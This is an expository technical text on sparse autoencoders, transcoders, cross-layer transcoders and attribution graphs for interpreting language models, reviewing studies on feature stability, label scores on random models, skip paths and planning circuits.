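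Even across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other. Some of these had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection, but the feature matched to it in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A good label therefore doesn't mean that another run would find the feature. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across runs than TopK SAEs, and smaller dictionaries were more consistent than larger ones. Transcoders have nearly the same design, so the question of whether another run would find the same features applies to them too.

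The features that don't reappear may matter less than one would expect from how many there are. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature had a close match in the others. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. Removing stable features damaged reconstruction and text prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

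The unstable features mostly concerned surface details. Substrings were mentioned in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Although the individual features changed between runs, together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. The activations contain real structure, but the SAE can divide it up in several equally good ways, just as $(3, 1)$ was the sum of two different pairs of directions in the earlier example.

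A small change to training may help. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_w\big(\lVert W_{\text{enc}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2\big)$$

The researchers fixed the length of the decoder directions at one, so in practice the penalty affected only the encoder. On Pythia 70M, the share of live features that matched across three runs rose from less than 2% to about 35%. They also steered with the features' decoder directions and used a judge model to assess whether the output had moved towards the label. The steering success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, while the average label score hardly changed.

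At the sparsity level used in the steering test, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features survived the penalty. Of those, 35% is about 600 shared features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared features grew far less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 of the surviving features and left the 115 without a valid label out of the steering test. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate to 8%. They suspect that the penalty works largely by shrinking the dictionary, but they did not compare the penalized SAE with an ordinary SAE of the same reduced size.

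### What the features leave out

Even a complete set of accurate labels would describe only the part of the activation that the SAE rebuilds. The rest, called the reconstruction error, does not seem to be just random noise that can be ignored. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear map to predict this error from the original activation. They could predict about half of the error vector's variance and, in many SAEs, over 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

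A missing feature would produce this kind of pattern, because if a dictionary has no feature for a disease, the error on texts about that disease will keep pointing in the same direction. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) provides some support for this explanation. SAEs trained specifically on clinical text left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of that error was linearly predictable.

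Adding features may not remove the other part of the error, which a linear map can't predict. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, this part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, when L0 was held fixed. An SAE trained on this part alone reconstructed it poorly, and its features were less interpretable. This part of the error also raised the model's loss in proportion to the error's size.

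### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

A model with random weights has learned no concepts, so one might expect SAE features from it to be hard to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a study they revised in January 2026, compared five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

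- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Fully randomised:** every weight replaced by random noise with the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix.
- **Randomised except for words:** the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent words at the model's input and output.
- **Untrained:** the model's actual starting weights.
- **Control:** the trained model, with fresh random noise in place of every input token's vector, so that the same word looks different each time.

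They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at various depths, with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as dimensions. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 random features from each SAE, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing.

In many settings, labels for the randomised and untrained models scored about as well as those for the trained model. Only the control was close to chance. Detection gave similar results, as did two measures of reconstruction, the variance explained and the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations. The results were most alike in the larger models. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores could distinguish a trained one-block model from a random one. The loss recovered by the SAE wasn't a fair comparison, because a random model predicts text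 badly with or without the SAE.

One explanation is that text is already sparse, and random layers preserve this. Suppose a token's vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ contains the strengths of a few concepts and $D$ their directions. A random matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

Only the directions change, so an SAE can still find a feature for a particular word from the strengths, which stay the same. In tests with small networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can even make their inputs look sparser. They don't claim to know which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

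One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, they calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$ in its strongest passages, and then the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "dog" has an entropy of zero, while one that fires equally on eight different words has an entropy of $\log 8$. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract there. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, which suggests that most features detected just one or a few words. Such features are easy to label, so they get high scores.

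Heap and colleagues claim that a high average label score can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in models with random weights, and they note that SAEs did find considerably more meaningful structure in models trained on chess than in random ones. Their own evidence comes from one family of models and one text dataset. They recommend routine comparisons with random models and better measures of how abstract a feature is.

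Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, they started each decoder direction at random and kept its cosine similarity to that starting point at 0.8 or above. On Gemma 2 2B, the labels for this SAE's features averaged 0.88 accuracy in a detection test, compared with 0.90 for a normal BatchTopK SAE. The partly random SAE also did about as well as the normal one at editing facts, such as changing the country a city is in without changing its language.

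This version was not entirely random, however. At a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start, a direction can have a learned part three-quarters as long as its random part. Stricter versions did clearly worse. Fully freezing the decoder in JumpReLU SAEs reduced the variance explained from 0.85 to 0.58. With the encoder of a BatchTopK SAE frozen, only about 30% of labels had an accuracy above 0.7. Learning the directions therefore helps, but scores on the usual tests barely differ between a fully trained dictionary and one that stays close to its random start. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of these tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

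They also tested SAEs on artificial activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct L0. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some were much rarer than others, as concepts in real text are, it recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and they mostly recovered the most common directions.

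## How a transcoder is trained, and how it compares with an autoencoder on the same layer

An SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features, partly because its input and its target are the same vector. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input.

Write $x$ for the layer's input and $y = \text{MLP}(x)$ for its output. Dunefsky and colleagues use the encoder and decoder of a basic SAE to turn $x$ into a prediction $\hat{y}$ of the output. The loss is again a squared error plus an L1 penalty on the feature values:

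$$L = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Only the input separates this from an SAE trained on the output of the same layer.

| | SAE on the MLP output | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Vector the encoder reads | $y$ | $x$ |
| Vector the decoder has to match | $y$ | $y$ |
| What an encoder direction detects | Something in the layer's output | Something in the layer's input |
| What a decoder direction writes | Part of the layer's output | Part of the layer's output |

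To train a transcoder, researchers record two vectors per token instead of one. They can still use TopK, JumpReLU or Matryoshka training. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) explains that the starting weights usually differ. An SAE's decoder often starts as a copy of its encoder, which helps it copy its input early in training. This would not help a transcoder, so its decoder starts at zero, which makes its first prediction the same vector for every token.

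### From describing a state to describing a computation

An SAE feature on the layer's output means the output contains a certain direction, while a transcoder feature means that when the layer's input contains enough of one direction, the layer adds a proportional amount of another. The transcoder feature is a claim about what the layer computes, and it should hold on text not yet examined.

Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with surnames. Suppose a researcher has SAEs before and after an MLP layer, and finds on one prompt that a feature for Polish surnames before the layer helps activate a feature after it. The researcher can't tell from this whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames have it on every prompt, because the effect depends on what all the layer's neurons are doing on that prompt. A transcoder feature reads and writes directions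 that are fixed after training, so the researcher can examine the connection without choosing a prompt.

The claim can still be false, because a transcoder is trained only to match the layer's outputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that features unlike any single neuron often respond to small input changes differently from the layer itself.

Checking whether a transcoder has found the right features is hard when nobody knows what they are, so Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model with known features. They trained a five-layer transformer on short children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer fire on any token, which makes the layer's output exactly a sum of eight known vectors. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time,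 and looked for the learned direction closest to each known vector.

The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder's decoder directions and 0.465 for the SAE's. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter as large (0.010 compared with 0.038). The transcoder still did better when the researchers changed the number of active features to 4 or 16, or used BatchTopK or Matryoshka training.

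Korznikov and colleagues find this surprising, since the SAE's input is also its target. But the SAE has to work out which eight overlapping vectors were added together, while the transcoder could do its task perfectly by learning the same computation as the layer. The test therefore favours the transcoder, even with the altered settings. It shows that a transcoder can come much closer than an SAE to a layer's true features if the layer is sparse, which ordinary MLP layers are not.

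### The rank limit and the skip path

A transcoder with few active features may be unable to copy even a very simple layer accurately. Suppose activations have three coordinates and the layer always returns minus half of its input. For the input $(2, 4, 6)$, the output is $(-1, -2, -3)$, and a single feature that reads along the input vector and writes along the output vector can produce it exactly. If the input changes to $(4, 4, 6)$, the output should become $(-2, -2, -3)$. With only that feature active, the prediction can change in size but not direction, so it can't match the new output.

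In general, if the set $S$ of active features stays the same, the prediction depends on the input through a single matrix:

$$\hat{y} = \text{constant} + \Big(\sum_{i \in S} d_i\, e_i^\top\Big)\, x$$

Here $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder directions of feature $i$. Each term has rank one, so with $k$ active features the matrix has rank at most $k$, and the output can vary in at most $k$ directions. An MLP layer with ReLU neurons is also linear as long as the same neurons stay on, but far more neurons are on at once, so its rank can be much higher. A larger dictionary helps because it has more sets of features to switch between, but the rank for each set is still at most $k$.

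Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path from input to output, which makes a skip transcoder:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

In the example, setting $W_{\text{skip}}$ to $-\tfrac12$ times the identity matrix reproduces the layer exactly without any features. In a real layer, the skip path can compute whatever part of the layer's computation is close to linear, leaving the features to compute the rest.

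The drawback is that $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a full matrix with no sparsity and no labels. Whatever passes through it improves the reconstruction but doesn't help a researcher understand individual concepts. The paper leaves interpreting the matrix to later work.

### Comparing them on the same layer

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the MLP layers of four models with up to 2 billion parameters, and plain transcoders on the smallest model. All used TopK and were trained on 8 billion tokens of text. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for about 500 features from each dictionary, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing and detection. They also measured how much the model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the layer's real output. The table gives results for three of the models, with 32 active features per token.

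| Model | Dictionary | Fuzzing | Detection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Pythia 160M | Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Pythia 160M | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 77.2% | 71.7% | 1.50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Skip transcoder | 85.7% | 79.4% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.53% |

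On Pythia, the plain transcoder had most of the skip transcoder's advantage over the SAE in label scores, but it raised the loss slightly more than the SAE did. Adding the skip path removed this disadvantage and hardly changed the scores. The loss figures are probably somewhat noisy, since the plain transcoder raised the loss more with 64 active features (1.46%) than with 32, even though more features should have helped.

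The gap in loss on Gemma is harder to interpret. The Gemma SAEs explained only 17% to 22% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 67% to 82% for the skip transcoders. On Pythia, SAEs explained 76% to 99%, so the Gemma SAEs may simply have been poor. There was also no plain transcoder for Gemma, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the skip path.

The SAEs in this comparison read the MLP layer's output. Many SAEs that researchers use, including the one with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, read the residual stream instead, and the study tested none of these. Paulo and colleagues argue that people who want dictionaries for several layers should consider transcoders rather than residual-stream SAEs, because residual-stream SAEs at neighbouring layers learn many of the same features. They also note that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ turns a skip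 transcoder into one that predicts the residual stream after the layer. But its features would still describe only what this one layer adds, because everything earlier layers wrote would pass through the skip path.

The choice of SAE may also explain part of the difference in label scores. A label describes where a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and the two encoders took different vectors as input. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this problem in their interpretability test by training the SAE on the MLP layer's *input*, which is also a transcoder's input. For one layer of Pythia 410M, they examined 50 random features from each dictionary without knowing which dictionary each came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's, a difference too small to mean much. However, 16 of the 38 SAE features seemed to fire on one token regardless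 of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features.

To compare reconstruction, Dunefsky and colleagues used SAEs on the MLP output. Across three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders raised the loss by the same amount as SAEs or less at a given L0. The researchers tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two in FLUX.1, an image generator, using identical designs and training for both. In all six settings, the transcoders' trade-off between sparsity and error was about the same as the SAEs' or slightly better.

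Describing a computation does not seem to make transcoders much less accurate or readable, and the skip version probably has a lower error. It is less certain whether their features are much easier to interpret than those of a good SAE.

A transcoder has a different target from an autoencoder, but it still has the problems that sparsity causes. For example, it can use one fewer active feature by building "starts with L" into its feature for "lion", which is called absorption. Paulo and colleagues measured absorption at several layers of three models and found that no method consistently had less. On Gemma, the skip transcoder had less absorption than the autoencoder at three of four layers but about twice as much at the other (53% compared with 26%), and the margins of error were often around 20 percentage points.

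Weak activations also remain a problem. Paulo and colleagues found that transcoder labels stayed accurate at weaker activations than SAE labels did. But Quirke and colleagues describe a skip-transcoder feature in a small model that fired on Python documentation at high strengths and in many different contexts at low ones. To eliminate weak activations, they tried forcing every active feature to have the value 1. Average label scores improved, but the model's loss rose more than with the ordinary version, and some features fired very often, one of them on over half of all tokens. When they weighted the label scores by how often each feature fired, the ordinary version scored slightly higher.

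### Features that write to many layers

Researchers can cover a whole model by training a separate transcoder for each layer. A concept that persists through the model then tends to appear as a feature in many of the transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, gives the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is Denmark. With per-layer transcoders, the researchers found a path of seven steps, each with one Copenhagen feature activating another.

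Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids such repetition. Each feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ adds up the contributions from all layers so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ contains the values of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. One Copenhagen feature at layer 1 can now supply what the later ones used to add, so a single step replaces the chain. Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another on a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare two such graphs for the same prompt, and the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer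 transcoders.

The extra decoders make a CLT much larger than a set of per-layer transcoders. A model with $L$ layers needs $L$ decoder matrices for per-layer transcoders and $L(L+1)/2$ for a CLT. For Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, that is 36 for per-layer transcoders and 666 for a CLT. With 32,768 features per layer and 4,096 numbers per activation, the CLT's decoders have about 89 billion weights, over ten times as many as Qwen3 8B itself.

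Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours. They argue that the computation is worthwhile because a CLT needs fewer features in total to perform as well as per-layer transcoders. With the same amount of training computation, their CLTs were better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about equal on others. In an image model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two designs performed very similarly as replacements for MLP layers, so the gain in accuracy may not be general. Open software such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) can now train CLTs, but it can't remove the computation that the decoders require.

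### Skipping steps

A CLT can also collapse steps that are not repetitions. Suppose a two-layer model checks whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the two results. Only four of the sixteen possible inputs lead to a "yes". A CLT could learn one first-layer feature for each of those four inputs and have them write the answer directly to the second layer's output. It would predict the output perfectly, but it would have no second-layer features, so its explanation would omit the step that combines the two results.

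*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a small logical model whose real steps are known. Cross-layer transcoders represented the model's multi-step computation as a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. In Ameisen and colleagues' version it is

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

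where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all of a feature's decoder directions into one long vector and $c$ is a constant. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Nine separate features that each write to one layer would have a total length of 9. The $\tanh$ also levels off, so a feature that is already strongly active can write to more layers almost for free. With TopK, which only counts active features, the extra writing costs nothing at all.

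Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then the two kinds of feature reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The CLT showed neither. If the model works the way the per-layer transcoders showed, the CLT's shorter explanation is wrong about how the model reaches the answer. They also note that even a CLT with no error on its training text might use a different mechanism from the model's and fail on unusual inputs.

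### One budget for all layers

A CLT's sparsity is also hard to set. With JumpReLU, which Ameisen and colleagues used, researchers may need several compute-heavy training runs to reach a particular L0. TopK fixes the number of active features directly, but its simplest version gives every layer the same number, although some layers are much harder to predict than others.

In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues let the layers share one limit on the number of features kept. For each token, they pooled the features of all 36 layers of Qwen3 8B and kept the 360 with the highest scores. A feature's score is its value multiplied by the length of its joined decoder vector, and it measures how much the feature would write in total. They compared this method with three alternatives, each with 32,768 features per layer.

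| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Dead features | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | not reported | 0.578 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

The replacement score is the share of influence on the model's answer that an attribution graph can trace back to the prompt through features alone, not through reconstruction error. Zhuo and colleagues averaged it over 100 prompts.

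The large lead over JumpReLU may be partly due to a weak baseline. The JumpReLU run missed its target of 360 active features, left two-fifths of its dictionary dead, and used the penalty from Gemma Scope 2 instead of the one above. Ordinary TopK is a fairer comparison, and the error fell by only about half a percentage point against it. The replacement score improved more substantially, from 0.577 to 0.617.

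A fixed number of active features also allows faster training, because the hardware can skip the inactive ones. Skipping them cut the time per step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds on 128 processors. TopK within each layer also fixes the total, so it should save a similar amount of time.

The remaining error is hard to remove, even with better allocation. Doubling the dictionary reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features reduced it by about 9%. If each further doubling of the dictionary had the same effect, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large.

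The shared budget mostly went to the layers that were hardest to predict. When each layer had an equal share of 10 features per token, over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 was unexplained. The new method gave most of the middle layers 12 to 14. But it also gave nearly 14 to layer 3, which was easy to predict, and fewer than one to the last layer. Zhuo and colleagues explain that early features can write to every later layer while using little more of the budget, so they partly replace features in the last layers.

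This is the same incentive that can make a CLT skip steps, and it can have more effect when the budget is shared. The higher replacement score is not evidence against skipped steps, because a shortcut from an early feature straight to the output counts in full even if the model doesn't use it.

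## Tracing a computation through transcoder features

A transcoder feature writes its decoder direction into the residual stream, and a feature in a later layer reads the stream by taking a dot product with its encoder direction. Dunefsky and colleagues use this to split the effect of one feature on another into two factors. If feature $i$ comes before feature $j$ and both act on the same token, $i$ contributes

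$$f_i(x) \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the value of $j$, before $j$ applies its threshold. The activation $f_i(x)$ depends on the prompt. The dot product of $i$'s decoder direction with $j$'s encoder direction does not, so it acts as a fixed weight between the two features.

Suppose the earlier feature has the decoder direction $(1, 0)$ and the later feature has the encoder direction $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the fixed weight between them is 0.5. If the earlier feature has an activation of 2 on one prompt and 6 on another, its contribution is 1 on the first and 3 on the second.

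SAEs on the residual stream before and after an MLP layer have no such weight, because the layer's neurons sit between them. Suppose an SAE feature raises the input of one neuron by 2. If the rest of the activation contributes $-3$, the total is $-1$, the ReLU returns zero, and the feature has no effect through this neuron. If the rest contributes $+3$, the neuron's output rises from 3 to 5 and the whole effect gets through. In general, the estimated effect of an earlier feature $z$ on a later one $z'$, by way of the layer's output $y$, is

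$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

and the last factor changes with the set of neurons that are on. A transcoder moves the nonlinearity inside its features, which leaves only additions and dot products between them.

### Reading the fixed weights

A researcher can use the weights to work out what a feature does without seeing any text that activates it. The dot product of the feature's encoder direction with the vector for each token in the vocabulary shows which tokens activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were name endings such as "owsky", "zyk" and "chenko", so it probably detects Polish and similar surnames.

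Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on randomly chosen features from a later layer, without looking at the words of any prompt. One feature received contributions from semicolon features on the current token and from features for a year, a surname and an opening bracket on earlier tokens. They guessed that it fired on semicolons between citations. They then looked at the texts that activated it most, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

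They also studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Earlier work had identified a late MLP layer as important. In a transcoder for this layer, the features that varied most over 100 such prompts fired on particular ranges of years and raised the probability of later ones. They then kept only the most variable features and switched off the rest. With fewer than 24 features, the transcoder preserved the model's preference for valid years better than the same number of neurons did. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised the probability of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not quite match the original layer, but a few features accounted for most of this behaviour.

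Large dictionaries make the weights harder to read. Any two features have a weight between them, even if they are never active together, and with millions of features some of these irrelevant weights are large by chance. Ameisen and colleagues looked up the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many led to features with no obvious relation to games. They got a more sensible list by multiplying each weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

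$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the earlier and later features. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the correction removes the inhibiting weight between them from the list even though it is strong.

Restricting the analysis to a narrow subject also helped. Among features active on two-digit addition, most connections made sense, such as one from a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to a feature for sums that end in 5. On broader subjects, Ameisen and colleagues found the weights hard to interpret, and they mostly traced one prompt at a time instead.

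### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps which features influenced which others, and the output, on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Replace the output of every MLP layer with the prediction of a cross-layer transcoder. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, which set how much each head takes from each token, and the numbers by which the normalising steps divide. Hold both at these values.
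3. Add the transcoder's error back at every layer and token, as a constant.
4. Draw a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature, each error and each likely next token.
5. Compute the direct effect of each node on every later one, and draw it as an edge.
6. Remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.
7. Group features that play the same role, and label the groups.
8. Change the features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

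Steps 2 and 3 are necessary because the replacement model is not very accurate on its own. A replacement model with 10 million features, built for an 18-layer research model, predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that were easy for the original model to predict, so the figure is lower than it would be on ordinary text. Adding the errors back guarantees that the outputs match exactly. This match doesn't measure the quality of the features, because even a useless transcoder would produce it with large enough errors.

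Freezing the attention patterns and the normalisation makes everything between features linear, including the routes from one token to another. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} \big(d_s^{\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J^{\ell}\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $d_s^{\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J^{\ell}$ adds up all the routes from there to $t$, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If the only route is the residual stream and $s$ writes to one layer, the formula reduces to the product in the first example. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold, so the graph accounts for all of its input. An error node has edges out but none in, because nothing in the graph explains where the error came from.

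To decide what to remove, the researchers take the absolute values of the edges into each node, rescale them to sum to 1, and multiply along each path. Suppose the answer "Austin" receives 3 units from a Texas feature and 1 from an error node. The Texas feature receives equal amounts from the token "Dallas" and another error node. The Texas feature then has 75% of the influence on the answer, and "Dallas" has $0.75 \times 0.5 = 37.5\%$. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, which removes roughly nine nodes in ten. For one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

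Researchers group features by hand, and the automatic methods Ameisen and colleagues tried did not work well enough to replace this. Grouping is needed partly because features split. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A group for "say 'during'" therefore has to contain different features on different prompts, and choosing them is partly a matter of judgement.

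### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

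The graph contained both routes. On the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of a capital. The Texas features and the capital-name features together activated features that promote "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed one group at a time in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and the model named the capital of a different state. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals made the model output something other than a capital.

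The researchers tested the middle step more directly by swapping features. They took the California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, switched them on in the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model looks up the capital of whichever state these features represent, because if the California features merely pushed it towards words associated with California, it would have no particular reason to choose the capital. Some swaps to places other than US states also worked, but they needed stronger activations.

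Some of these checks are weaker evidence than they seem. The intervention method holds the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects within those layers automatically match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer, which aren't guaranteed to match it.

### How much a graph covers

Ameisen and colleagues measure coverage with two scores. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score, used above to compare cross-layer transcoders, is stricter because it counts only influence that traces back to the prompt. In the small Dallas example, the replacement score is 0.375, although features supply three-quarters of the answer's direct input.

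The difference matters because errors accumulate along a path. For one prompt, completed with "telephone", a cross-layer transcoder and per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37 respectively. Shorter paths could explain most of this gap. The average path lengths in the Copenhagen example were 2.3 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer ones. If each step keeps 80% and 78% of the influence respectively, about 60% and 40% remains at the end of the path. This calculation is rough because the lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that better features account for little of the higher score.

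More recent transcoders show the same pattern. The best one Zhuo and colleagues trained had an average completeness of 0.902, far above its replacement score of 0.617.

Even a high score doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter. Graphs do especially poorly on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what made the model refuse. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model's answer may depend on one feature having switched another off.

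Researchers can also test whether the model responds to changes as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also made the same small changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement model. The effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the agreement got much worse over further layers, so short paths through a graph are more reliable than long ones.

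### Looking for plans

These graphs can help researchers find out whether a model plans ahead without writing its plan down. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was given a line of verse ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them there changed the final word, while suppressing them at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

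Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used it to look for planning in five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count an internal representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model to write both that word (forward planning) and a context that suits it (backward planning). Predicting the future word from the activations is not enough, because this would also be possible for a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 without planning.

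The simplest task was to choose between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right choice is "an" only because "accountant" follows it. The 14B model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". In the 14B model's graphs, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an".

Hanna and Ameisen checked this by changing the features for the planned word. Setting them to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely. When a model wrongly chose "a", multiplying these features by five greatly improved its performance, even in the 4B and 8B models, but multiplying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because the models choose "a", the more common word, by default.

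Most of the influence of the planned-word features seems to pass through other features, as the graphs indicate. The "accountant" direction could instead have raised the score of "an" directly, so the researchers tested this by changing the planned-word features while holding all the others fixed. The effects became much weaker. The transcoders in this study covered one layer each, so the shortcuts that cross-layer transcoders can learn do not affect these intermediate steps.

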